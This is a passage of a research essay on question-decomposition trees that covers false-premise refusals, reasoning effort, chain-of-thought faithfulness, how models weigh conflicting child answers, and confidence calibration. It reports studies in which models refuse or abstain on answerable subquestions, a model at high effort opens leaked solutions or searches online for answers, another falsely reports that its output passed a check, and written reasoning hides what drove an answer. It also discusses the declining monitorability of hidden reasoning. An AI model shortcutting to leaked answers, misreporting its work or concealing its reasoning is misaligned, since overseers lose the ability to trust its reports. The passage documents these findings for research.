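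They also scored whole responses from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores on the assumption that 13% of questions have a false premise. Answering the question directly scored best, and first asking the model whether the question contained a false premise scored worst. But on sound questions the score measured only whether the response tried to correct something true, so it shows little about whether the answers were right. It also treats missing a false premise and "correcting" a true one as equally bad, which they may not be in a decomposition tree.

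With the web-search figures and p at 13%, the inequality shows that the check is worthwhile for single facts if answering a bad subquestion does at least 1.7 times as much harm as refusing a sound one. For the cancer premises, the harm must be at least 4.8 times as great. Both thresholds would be higher for a model that already catches some false premises unaided.

The diagnosis suggests a less strict check with three outcomes: the records support the premise, contradict it, or don't mention it. The child would refuse to answer only if the records contradict the premise, and would attach a note to its answer if they don't mention it. This should reduce false refusals, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

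### Sending the question back

A refusal is most useful when it goes back to the worker who can fix the question. The child worker should say what the problem is, because the parent's next step depends on it. If the child reports that "the records do not list ages," the parent knows to look for other records. If the child only says "I can't answer this," the parent might send the same subquestion to someone else.

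The child should also answer the corrected question when it can. A reply such as "The clinic is still open, and it has seen 900 patients so far" gives the parent both the correction and a usable figure. Suzgun and colleagues found that detecting a false premise and answering the corrected question are partly separate skills. The chatbot that detected the most false premises, 80% of them, came second in accuracy on the altered questions, while one that detected 59% came first because it was better at finding the right source.

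Sending questions back should make each false refusal less harmful, since the parent can confirm the premise and ask again, but it does not make false refusals rarer. Each return also uses part of the tree's budget, and a parent and child that keep disagreeing could pass the same subquestion back and forth, a form of the cycling seen in Turkomatic. Limiting each subquestion to one return would prevent this. After that, the child would give its best answer and state the premise it still doubts.

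## How much reasoning happens inside one node

The claim that people think harder than models about how to answer a sound subquestion was plausible when models answered at once. A person with 90 seconds can work out one figure, write it down and use it to get the next, whereas GPT-3 began its reply immediately unless the prompt told it to go step by step. Reasoning models no longer have this limitation, so the claim needs testing again.

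### How a model reasons at length

A model can do only a limited amount of computing before each word it writes, which is too little for a complex problem. It can work around this limit by writing an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down working for a hard maths problem. To find this year's average wait at Hospital A, a reasoning model might total the waits month by month, recount June because its total looks too low, and then divide. The parent usually receives only the final answer, "31 days".

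Many current models have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, but it is an unreliable guide to how much a model reasons. In *HireWatch* (2026), a test of whether models comply with employment law, all three models wrote more reasoning at high effort than at low, but the size of the increase varied widely. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the setting had almost no effect on the length of reasoning on arithmetic problems. It suggests that the setting mainly puts an upper limit on reasoning, while training determines how much each problem gets. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), where Claude Opus 5 chose between fixed options, it wrote visible reasoning in none of its 720 answers at medium effort and in only 21.8% at maximum effort. Researchers therefore need to record how many tokens a model used, as well as the setting.

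### Subquestions with many steps

Reasoning models have a clear advantage when an answer depends on a chain of steps. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) gave models shuffled statements about where points lie on a grid, such as "A is to the left of B", and asked for the direction from one point to another. The table compares GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, with o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model.

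| Statements to combine | GPT-4o accuracy | o4-mini accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 29% | 65% |
| 10 | 21% | 52% |

Longer chains defeated newer models too. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse at 50 statements and were close to guessing at 100.

If ten nodes each interpret one statement with 99% accuracy, as in the one-statement result, all ten are right about 90% of the time. With perfect recomposition, a tree could therefore raise GPT-4o's accuracy on ten-statement puzzles from 21% to about 90%. The same tree would help o4-mini less, since o4-mini already gets 52% by itself.

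As the chains grew longer, ordinary models tended to guess, while reasoning models tended to abstain. McPheat and colleagues counted abstentions as errors because every puzzle had an answer. In a decomposition tree, an abstention would at least prompt the parent node to split the subquestion further.

This seems to conflict with AbstentionBench, where training a model to reason made it abstain less on bad questions, but a long puzzle is a different problem from a question with no answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models told to answer directly recognised 77.1% of undetermined questions as undetermined, while those told to reason at the greatest length recognised 62.1%. The instruction barely affected accuracy on questions that had an answer. A reasoning model may therefore give up on a hard subquestion that it could have answered in pieces, and may also answer a subquestion that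 has no answer.

### The same model at different effort levels

GPT-4o and o4-mini differ in more than reasoning, so a cleaner test is to change only the effort setting of a single model. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two sets of computing jobs.

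Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. At medium effort, the open model Inkling solved 21 science questions that it had failed at low effort, and failed five that it had solved. On one set of 89 computing jobs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, and failed eight that it had solved. These jobs were run only once at each level, and repeated runs on another benchmark produced such reversals about as often as expected by chance, so the losses don't show that more effort made particular jobs harder. But a parent normally gets only one run too, so it can't count on higher effort to get right everything that lower effort would have.

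The benefit of more reasoning also depends on the model. *CaveBench* (2026) tested models on 200 six-step questions about physical apparatus shown in images. High reasoning effort raised Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. One suggested explanation is that a model reasoning for longer picks up more details of an image but may misinterpret them and then build on its mistakes.

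Models check their own work more at higher effort. On computing jobs that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On jobs it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5, so the extra checks often didn't change the outcome. In one job, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the external test of that requirement. Its low-effort run passed. Checking its own work helps a model catch a miscount, but is less likely to reveal that it has misunderstood the parent's request.

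More effort also wastes money on easy questions. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues got better value by starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only when a check showed that the answer was wrong. On the science questions, this cost a median of 41.5% less across models than always using the highest effort, and was at least as accurate. Part of the advantage comes from the second attempt. The method also needs a reliable external check, which a parent rarely has for a child's answer. Letting models choose their own effort from the task description gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random.

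A little reasoning may be enough for a small subquestion. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), low effort led to better decisions than no reasoning, but medium and high effort brought no detectable further improvement. High effort was also slower, with 91.1% of answers arriving within ten seconds, compared with 99.8% at low effort. If a tree has 20 subquestions, each with a ten-second limit, and delays are independent, all the answers arrive on time in 96% of runs at low effort and 16% at high effort.

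### When the model divides the problem badly

Long reasoning can also make a model's answers less accurate. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models records of games with hidden rules and asked them to work out the rules. In the chess version, some pieces moved in familiar ways and others followed invented rules, such as moving in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the familiar rules. On one invented rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while reasoning models scored below 25%.

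This comparison used different models rather than varying the reasoning of a single model. Two of the four reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, were 32-billion-parameter versions, and their smaller size relative to DeepSeek-V3 may explain part of the gap. But o3, a leading reasoning model at the time, also did worse than the ordinary models on invented rules.

Jin and colleagues blame three kinds of mistake: setting the wrong subtask, solving it wrongly, and stopping at the wrong point. They describe how an error changes from one reasoning step to the next as:

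eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ) eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here eₖ is the error after step k, and αₖ measures how well the step addresses the remaining error, from −1 to 1. The weight γₖ is how much the step can change the model's answer, and εₖ is a random slip. Suppose an estimate of the average wait starts 8 days off, each step has a weight of 0.5, and there are no slips. Four well-aimed steps (α = 1) reduce the error to half a day, while four misdirected ones (α = −0.5) increase it to 19.5 days.

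In this model, expected error falls until reasoning reaches a best length, then rises again. The rise depends on the assumption that steps vary in how well they are aimed, which adds a separate term to the error. If every step had the same weight and aim, the starting error and the random slips together could only make the total fall steadily or rise steadily as reasoning gets longer.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, reach a best length by another route. They treat a question as a choice among N possible answers and reasoning as a series of n smaller choices with m options each, so that N = mⁿ. Up to a common factor, their limits on the error are:

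answering at once: N^(2/d)

answering in n steps: n × m^(2/d)

Here d is the number of dimensions the model effectively uses to represent its input. The table uses 4,096 possible answers and d = 3, a value from one of the paper's illustrations.

| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 15.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 19.0 |

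The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about 4.5 here. Steps finer than this add more chances of error than they remove. For a question with only four possible answers, the total error in relative units is 2.5 when answering at once and 3.2 when using two yes-or-no steps. Subquestions at the bottom of a tree are often about that small, so a model may do better to answer them directly. But the calculation assumes that every wrong step makes the final answer wrong, while reasoning models sometimes catch and correct their own mistakes. It explains why a best length might exist, but a designer can't use it to find that length.

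### Private decomposition

A reasoning model can divide a subquestion into smaller ones without creating new nodes. Ought's specification limited each worker to 15 minutes and counted the calls between workers. A call to a reasoning model has no comparable limit unless the designer adds one. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, its average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls as effort increased. If a researcher records such a run as one node, that node contains as many calls as a small tree.

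A correct root answer is harder to interpret when the root worker can do much of the reasoning itself. Suppose the root worker at Hospital A is a reasoning model with access to all the records. It could work out the answer privately and use the child answers only to write its reply, but someone looking at the tree diagram would think the children did the work. A control without the tree, using the same model, records and reasoning effort, would show whether the tree added anything. If the control used less effort, any benefit from the extra reasoning would look like a benefit of the tree.

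More effort can also weaken the context limit. In one of Sun and colleagues' benchmarks, the files' edit history contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. The researchers then removed the history and restricted internet access. At extra-high effort, the model still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A child with web access might find a published evaluation of the booking rule and use its conclusion instead of analysing the records. Telling the child to use only the records may not stop it, so the designer should remove web access.

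Letting a child decompose its task privately can help when the parent's plan is poor. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, advises users to delete some old step-by-step instructions because they may constrain newer models and lead to worse solutions. This is practical advice, not a measured result. If it is right, a parent should say what it needs and let the child choose the method, though the tree's written plan then becomes a less complete record of the work.

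Limiting the tokens a model may write is the obvious way to keep a node small, but newer models may do more reasoning within the same limit. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some design changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a method that improves OpenAI's Astra but makes less of its thinking visible. According to Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping the written reasoning interpretable.

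### Whether the written reasoning shows how the model got its answer

Reading the private working might seem to restore the record that the tree has lost. That works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this as a path from the prompt P through the written reasoning C to the answer A:

P → C → A

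A model's written reasoning is unfaithful if the prompt influences the answer in a way the reasoning doesn't show. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested for this by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). A leading subquestion such as "By how much did waits fall?" is also a hint, so a child node's reasoning may not mention that the wording influenced its answer.

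*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards to choose an intermediate value that would lead to 4. The review also describes models that make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it internally without writing the correction. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases where the reasoning left out important parts of a model's decision.

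Written steps seem to matter more when the question is hard. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that small models had answered correctly, altered one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and made the models continue. With Gemma-2 9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge exam questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. When they altered only numbers, the rate of wrong answers was about 16 times higher on hard arithmetic than on the school problems.

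On easy questions, the model often reached the right answer regardless of what was in the written reasoning. On hard ones it relied more on that reasoning, which made the reasoning more informative but also made an early mistake more likely to spread. In a small DeepSeek model trained to reason, fewer errors spread on every kind of question. These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so a question that is hard for them may be easy for a current model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other findings that fit this pattern: reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

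Faithful reasoning is not necessarily correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. Reasoning text is also becoming less useful for supervision. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

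The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often give plausible reasons for a choice without knowing what influenced it. A note in a human worker's workspace is therefore also incomplete evidence of how she reached her answer.

### People with seconds or minutes

A person with Mosaic's 90 seconds per node may spend most of that time reading, but a person with 15 minutes can work through several steps. Saying that people reason more deeply than models therefore means little without also giving the people's time limit and the model's effort level.

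There is some evidence that people and models find the same things hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens models used on the same items. Models tended to use more tokens on items where people took longer, even after the researchers adjusted for item length.

One way to match their budgets is by cost, including the time someone spends waiting. Sun and colleagues add the two together:

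full cost = price of the answer + hourly wage × hours spent waiting

*Late but Valuable* values waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. At that rate, 90 seconds of a person's work costs $0.84, before counting anyone's wait for the answer. A high-effort model answer cost $0.00075, and 99% of calls finished within 14.2 seconds, adding at most $0.13 each for waiting. Ignoring waiting time, the model could make about 1,100 attempts for the price of one by a person. Counting it, the model could make only a few attempts in sequence, or many more in parallel.

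A fair test would give people several time limits and the model several effort levels on the same subquestions, then plot accuracy against full cost for both. If the lines crossed, which worker is better would depend on the budget. No published study seems to have done this for the nodes of a decomposition tree.

### Which errors shrink and which remain

Without such a test, it is too early to say that models reason more deeply than people at every node. But the old claim is no longer a good reason to prefer a person for a subquestion that takes a minute or two, because reasoning models are less likely to lose track after a few steps and sometimes catch their own miscounts.

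More reasoning inside a node mostly doesn't fix errors that begin outside it. The worker with this year's records from Hospital A can't discover the second clinic by thinking longer, because those records don't mention it. If "wait" means one thing in the parent and another in the records, a worker who reasons carefully may still answer the wrong question very accurately.

Extended reasoning also creates errors that a quick answer could not contain. A child may set itself a misleading subtask that no other worker sees, look up a conclusion instead of working it out, or finish after the parent has stopped waiting. The parent must decide how much to trust the reply, which may show none of this.

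## Weighing child answers against what the worker already knows

A parent often has some idea of the answer before its child replies. The root worker at Hospital A may believe that no new clinic opened around the time of the booking rule, and then a child reports that one did. She defers too much if she gives up a correct answer for a child's wrong one, and too little if she overrules a child that is right. A worker who always accepts the child's answer never makes the second mistake, so a test that counts only that mistake can make a careless worker look good.

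### The ideal case

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. Let p be the worker's confidence in A and c the share of the time the child is right. If the child answers B, the worker's confidence in A should become:

p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c]

A worker who is 70% sure of A and hears B from a child that is right 80% of the time should lower her confidence in A to 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 37%, and switch to B. If the child is right only 60% of the time, her confidence in A should fall to 0.28 ÷ 0.46, or about 61%, and she should keep A. With two options, she should switch only when the child's accuracy is higher than her initial confidence.

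The formula assumes the child and the worker err independently. If both are runs of one model relying on the same memory, the child's agreement adds almost no evidence. The formula also needs a value for c, which a parent rarely has. If the question is whether a clinic opened, c should be high for a child that has read the hospital's announcements, even if the child is the same model as its parent.

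Recent models can do this kind of arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models broke the rules of probability when they answered without reasoning, but gave nearly exact results over ten pieces of evidence when they reasoned first. But a parent in a tree usually receives a conflicting answer without being asked to calculate anything.

### When models defer too much

Early experiments suggested that models keep to what they already know when a passage contradicts it. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traced much of this to the crude replacement. One such passage called London the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The researchers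 then had ChatGPT write whole, fluent passages that contradicted a model's answer. When given two of these with a short factual question, GPT-4 kept its original answer only 8.9% of the time, and ChatGPT 3.7%. A wrong child answer from a language model will usually be fluent too, so a model at the parent node may accept it over a correct answer it already had.

An implausible answer is easier to resist. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered figures and names in documents and compared six models' answers with and without the documents. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of one drug as 20 mg, when it was 30 mg. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 mg or 45 mg, but kept its own when the document gave 300 mg. Similarly, a parent might accept 13 days from a child that miscopied 31, but would be more likely to question 310.

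Across the whole test, GPT-4o followed a wrong document 60.8% of the time when its own answer had been right, and kept its own wrong answer 4.1% of the time when the document was right. For Claude Opus, the figures were 31.3% and 4.2%. The models were also more likely to adopt the document's answer when they were less confident in their own.

Newer models can be just as compliant. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models on 450 factual questions, each preceded by one false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it looks, since a sentence placed just before a question can read as a request to use it. When the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence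 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%. DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time.

Several child answers that agree are harder to resist than one. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open models answer questions alone, then showed them invented answers from other models. The table covers broad exam questions (MMLU), hard science questions (GPQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

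| Questions | Right answers given up to one wrong peer | Right answers given up to four wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11.2% | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 36.5% | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 42.5% | 71.0% | 94.3% |

Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to abandon. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at right answers that a model had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

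The models deferred most on questions where they could not check the answer, which is sensible up to a point. A one-line reason swayed them slightly more than a bare answer did, and a show of certainty swayed them less, so a parent may give less weight to a child that adds "I am completely sure."

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, concluded from four small models that wrong peers do more harm than right peers do good. Unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous right peers raised the share of wrong answers that they corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. But the comparison group already included three right peers out of six, so switching to six wrong peers was a bigger change than switching to six right ones. These figures are also averages over models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B gave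 up 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave up only 18.4% and corrected only 5.0%. In Hussain and Nielbo's larger set of models, right peers changed more answers than wrong peers did on all three kinds of question.

### Labels on the answer

Labeling an answer with its source can help if the source is a guide to accuracy. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models facing contradictory facts preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users, which is a defensible ranking for many questions. But *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that adding a citation made models less accurate, even on claims they would otherwise have judged correctly.

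Models also respond to labels that carry no information. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models seven identical wrong answers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time with no label, 17.4% when the label said it came from AI assistants, and 11.8% when the label said it came from people. The difference between people and no label could be due to chance. When the labels divided models into arbitrary blue and green groups, the models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time if it was labelled as coming from their own group and 4.2% if it was labelled as coming from the other. When the models reasoned before answering, the unlabelled rate fell to 6.7% and most of the label effects disappeared.

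In a tree that mixes people and models, labeling each child answer "human" or "AI" could therefore change how much the parent relies on it. It would be safer to leave out these labels and instead say what the child had read.

Reasoning does not protect every model from misleading cues. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), models acted as judges, and even a hedged remark with no authority behind it flipped about 10% of their correct verdicts. The most capable judges put in more effort after seeing a misleading cue but still deferred to it.

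### When models defer too little

A model is more likely to keep its answer against contrary evidence when its context also contains supporting evidence. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its original answer and one opposing it, it kept that answer 65.4% of the time. With two passages opposing and one supporting, it still kept the answer about half the time. They call this confirmation bias, but two equally reliable reports that disagree should cancel out, so a worker who was more than 50% sure beforehand should keep her answer every time in the one-to-one case.

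Sensitivity to order is harder to defend. PaLM 2, a Google model, kept its original answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came second. If a program always lists child answers in the same order, a parent with this sensitivity would be biased in the same direction at every node.

The model's own earlier answer has an especially strong effect. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told the model that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same answer or the opposite one. This adviser was invented, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy freely. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. In some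 trials, they hid the model's first answer from it before it chose again.

Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer after opposing advice 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time when it was visible. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, showing it made no clear difference. The model still stuck to its visible answer in a separate test that used invented cities and supplied all the latitudes in the prompt, so a conflict between memory and supplied text does not explain the effect.

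Gemma gave opposing advice far too much weight when its first answer was hidden. The table compares its behaviour with the rule from the ideal case.

| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Ideal worker switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question carries no information, yet it changed most answers that Gemma held with less than 77% confidence. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. In the example of the worker who is 70% sure and the child who is right 60% of the time, her confidence should drop by about 9 points. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave her at about 47%, so she would wrongly switch to the child's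 answer.

Hiding the parent's first guess is therefore not a simple fix for overconfidence in that guess. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and about 9 points too high when it was visible. Showing the answer gave the better result only because two errors partly offset each other. GPT-4o also showed both errors, but neither model is close to the best of late 2026.

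Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also became more resistant after committing to an answer. In Jeripity Venkata's test, they followed the false sentence about 85% of the time if they had answered in an earlier turn, and about 71% of the time for well-known facts. Telling GPT-5.5 in a single prompt what it had "said" made almost no difference. The program that runs a tree may therefore change how much weight the parent gives a child answer by keeping the parent's first guess in the conversation.

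### Why instructions only shift the balance

Telling the parent to be more sceptical can make it reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such prompts, and each one that helped models keep their right answers also made them reject more correct answers from peers. The strongest prompt asked the model to reflect on its answer. On MMLU, it increased the share of right answers kept by 7.9 percentage points but reduced the share of possible corrections accepted by 15.3 points. It would help overall only if the parent is right nearly twice as often as the child when they disagree. In a tree where the child has the records, the child is more likely to be right.

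Working through the question did better, but only on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer itself. In those subjects, the share of right answers that the model kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of wrong answers that it corrected rose by 9.6 points. Working through the question had no clear effect on either share in subjects that depend on recall.

This suggests giving the parent something to check. The root worker at Hospital A cannot work out the average wait by reasoning alone, but she can confirm the child's answer of 31 days if the child also returns the monthly totals. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or running a calculation would help in the same way, though they did not test this.

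### How people take advice

People usually lean towards their own view. In a judge-advisor experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise her own. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives the standard measure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from her own estimate towards the advice she receives. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The average is typically about 0.3. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this tendency to favour one's own estimate egocentric discounting. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) later reviewed 129 datasets with 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. They found that people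 moved 32% of the way towards advice described as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when the advice was described as high in quality.

At Hospital A, a worker who expects a wait of 41 days and hears 31 from a child would settle on about 36 days, even if she thought the child was good. Whether that is a mistake depends on what each of them has seen. If their estimates are equally accurate and independent, the best weight on the child's estimate is 0.5, but if only the child has read the records, the weight should be close to 1.

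An average weight can also describe behaviour that nobody showed. If three people in ten adopt the advice fully and seven ignore it, the mean weight is 0.3, though no one compromised. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick raised this objection to reporting only the mean. The difference matters in a tree because 36 days is a small error in the final figure, while ignoring the child's answer may change the verdict on the booking rule.

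More child answers do not necessarily help a human worker. Yaniv (2012) cites a finding that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two, four or eight of them. With n independent advisers as accurate as the worker, the advisers' total weight should be n ÷ (n + 1), which is 67% for two and 89% for eight. A person would therefore waste the most information at nodes with many children.

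*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two likely causes of underweighting advice. People adjust too little from their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Sending reasons with a child answer should reduce the second problem, although a wrong answer can also come with a persuasive reason.

People sometimes defer to other answers instead of discounting them. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, they went along with a unanimous group's obviously wrong judgment about a third of the time, and the people shown GPT-5-mini's suggestions usually followed even the wrong ones. Both people and models can cling to an answer they have already given or yield to a group whose members agree, so it is too simple to call people stubborn and models compliant.

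### When the worker already knows the root answer

A model's broad knowledge makes it harder to tell whether a tree worked. If the root worker can answer the root question from memory, a correct root answer doesn't show whether the subquestions or child answers were good. The worker may overrule a wrong child answer without mentioning it, which hides the error. Overruling is useful if someone just wants the right answer, but not in a test of decomposition. Ought had less trouble with prior knowledge, since its judges did no better than chance on claims without evidence.

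In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved small arithmetic problems either in one step or by dividing them into three parts. It got every final answer right with both methods, so accuracy could not show whether dividing the problems had helped.

The simplest check is a no-tree control, in which the same model answers the root question without the subquestions or the evidence. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right and the tree gets 84. The tree may have fixed four wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or fixed 14 and spoiled ten, so the researcher should compare the results question by question. Repeating the control with all the evidence would show whether dividing the problem helped.

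Another check uses facts the model cannot know. *ClashEval* included questions about news from March 2024, which the models of the time could not answer properly without the articles. Recent facts are no longer a useful test once newer models have trained on them, or if the worker can search the web. Invented facts stay unknown for longer. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces familiar names, dates and numbers in documents with invented ones but keeps the question and the steps to the answer the same. If accuracy falls after such a change, part of the original score probably came from memory, though unfamiliar names may also make the text harder to follow.

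The most direct check is to stop the tree before recomposition, replace one child answer with a wrong one and let the parent finish. At Hospital A, changing this year's average wait from 31 days to 43 should turn a fall into a rise. The planted answer has to be plausible and matter to the root answer. As with reworded questions, some answers would have changed anyway, so the researcher also reruns the tree without the planted error. If 30 of 50 root answers change with the error and five change without it, the effect is 50 percentage points. How to interpret that effect depends on whether the worker could already have known the correct answer.

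| Facts in the tree | Root answer follows the planted error | Root answer stays right |
|---|---|---|
| Real and familiar | The child answer outweighed the worker's memory | Memory or another child answer may have overruled it |
| Invented | The child answer decided the result, and the worker found no conflict | The worker used other evidence in the tree, or never relied on that child |

If the root answer follows the planted error, that is good evidence that the tree's answers determine the result, but it also means one bad child answer can make the result wrong. The researcher can also run the test in reverse by replacing a wrong child answer with the right one. If the root answer stays wrong, the worker may be deferring too little to the child answers, or may have failed at recomposition. Giving the correct child answers to a new worker who has not committed to an answer would help distinguish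 these two causes.

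## Confidence reports from model and human workers

The rule for weighing a child answer depends on the answer's chance of being right, which a parent seldom knows. The easiest remedy is to have each worker report a confidence with its answer, such as "31 days, 95% sure". The parent can multiply these confidences to judge the whole tree, or pass doubtful subquestions to someone else. Both uses depend on how often the worker's answers are right when it reports 95% confidence.

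### Calibration and discrimination

A worker is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, for example if 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. A worker discriminates well if they report more confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A worker can be well calibrated but discriminate badly, or the reverse. In this invented example, three workers each answer ten subquestions and get six right.

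| Worker | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| C | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For B, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. The result can change with the choice of groups.

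AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

The Brier score depends on calibration, discrimination and the worker's accuracy:

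Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The Brier score counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. B has the worst Brier score, but a parent that rechecked every answer B gave with 85% confidence would find all four errors. A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help the parent choose which answers to recheck. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) draws the same contrast: users misinterpret a badly calibrated score, but they learn nothing from one that doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers.

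### Getting a number from a worker

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. A program can also run the subquestion ten times and count how often the answers agree, or read the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating these methods as interchangeable, because they measure different things.

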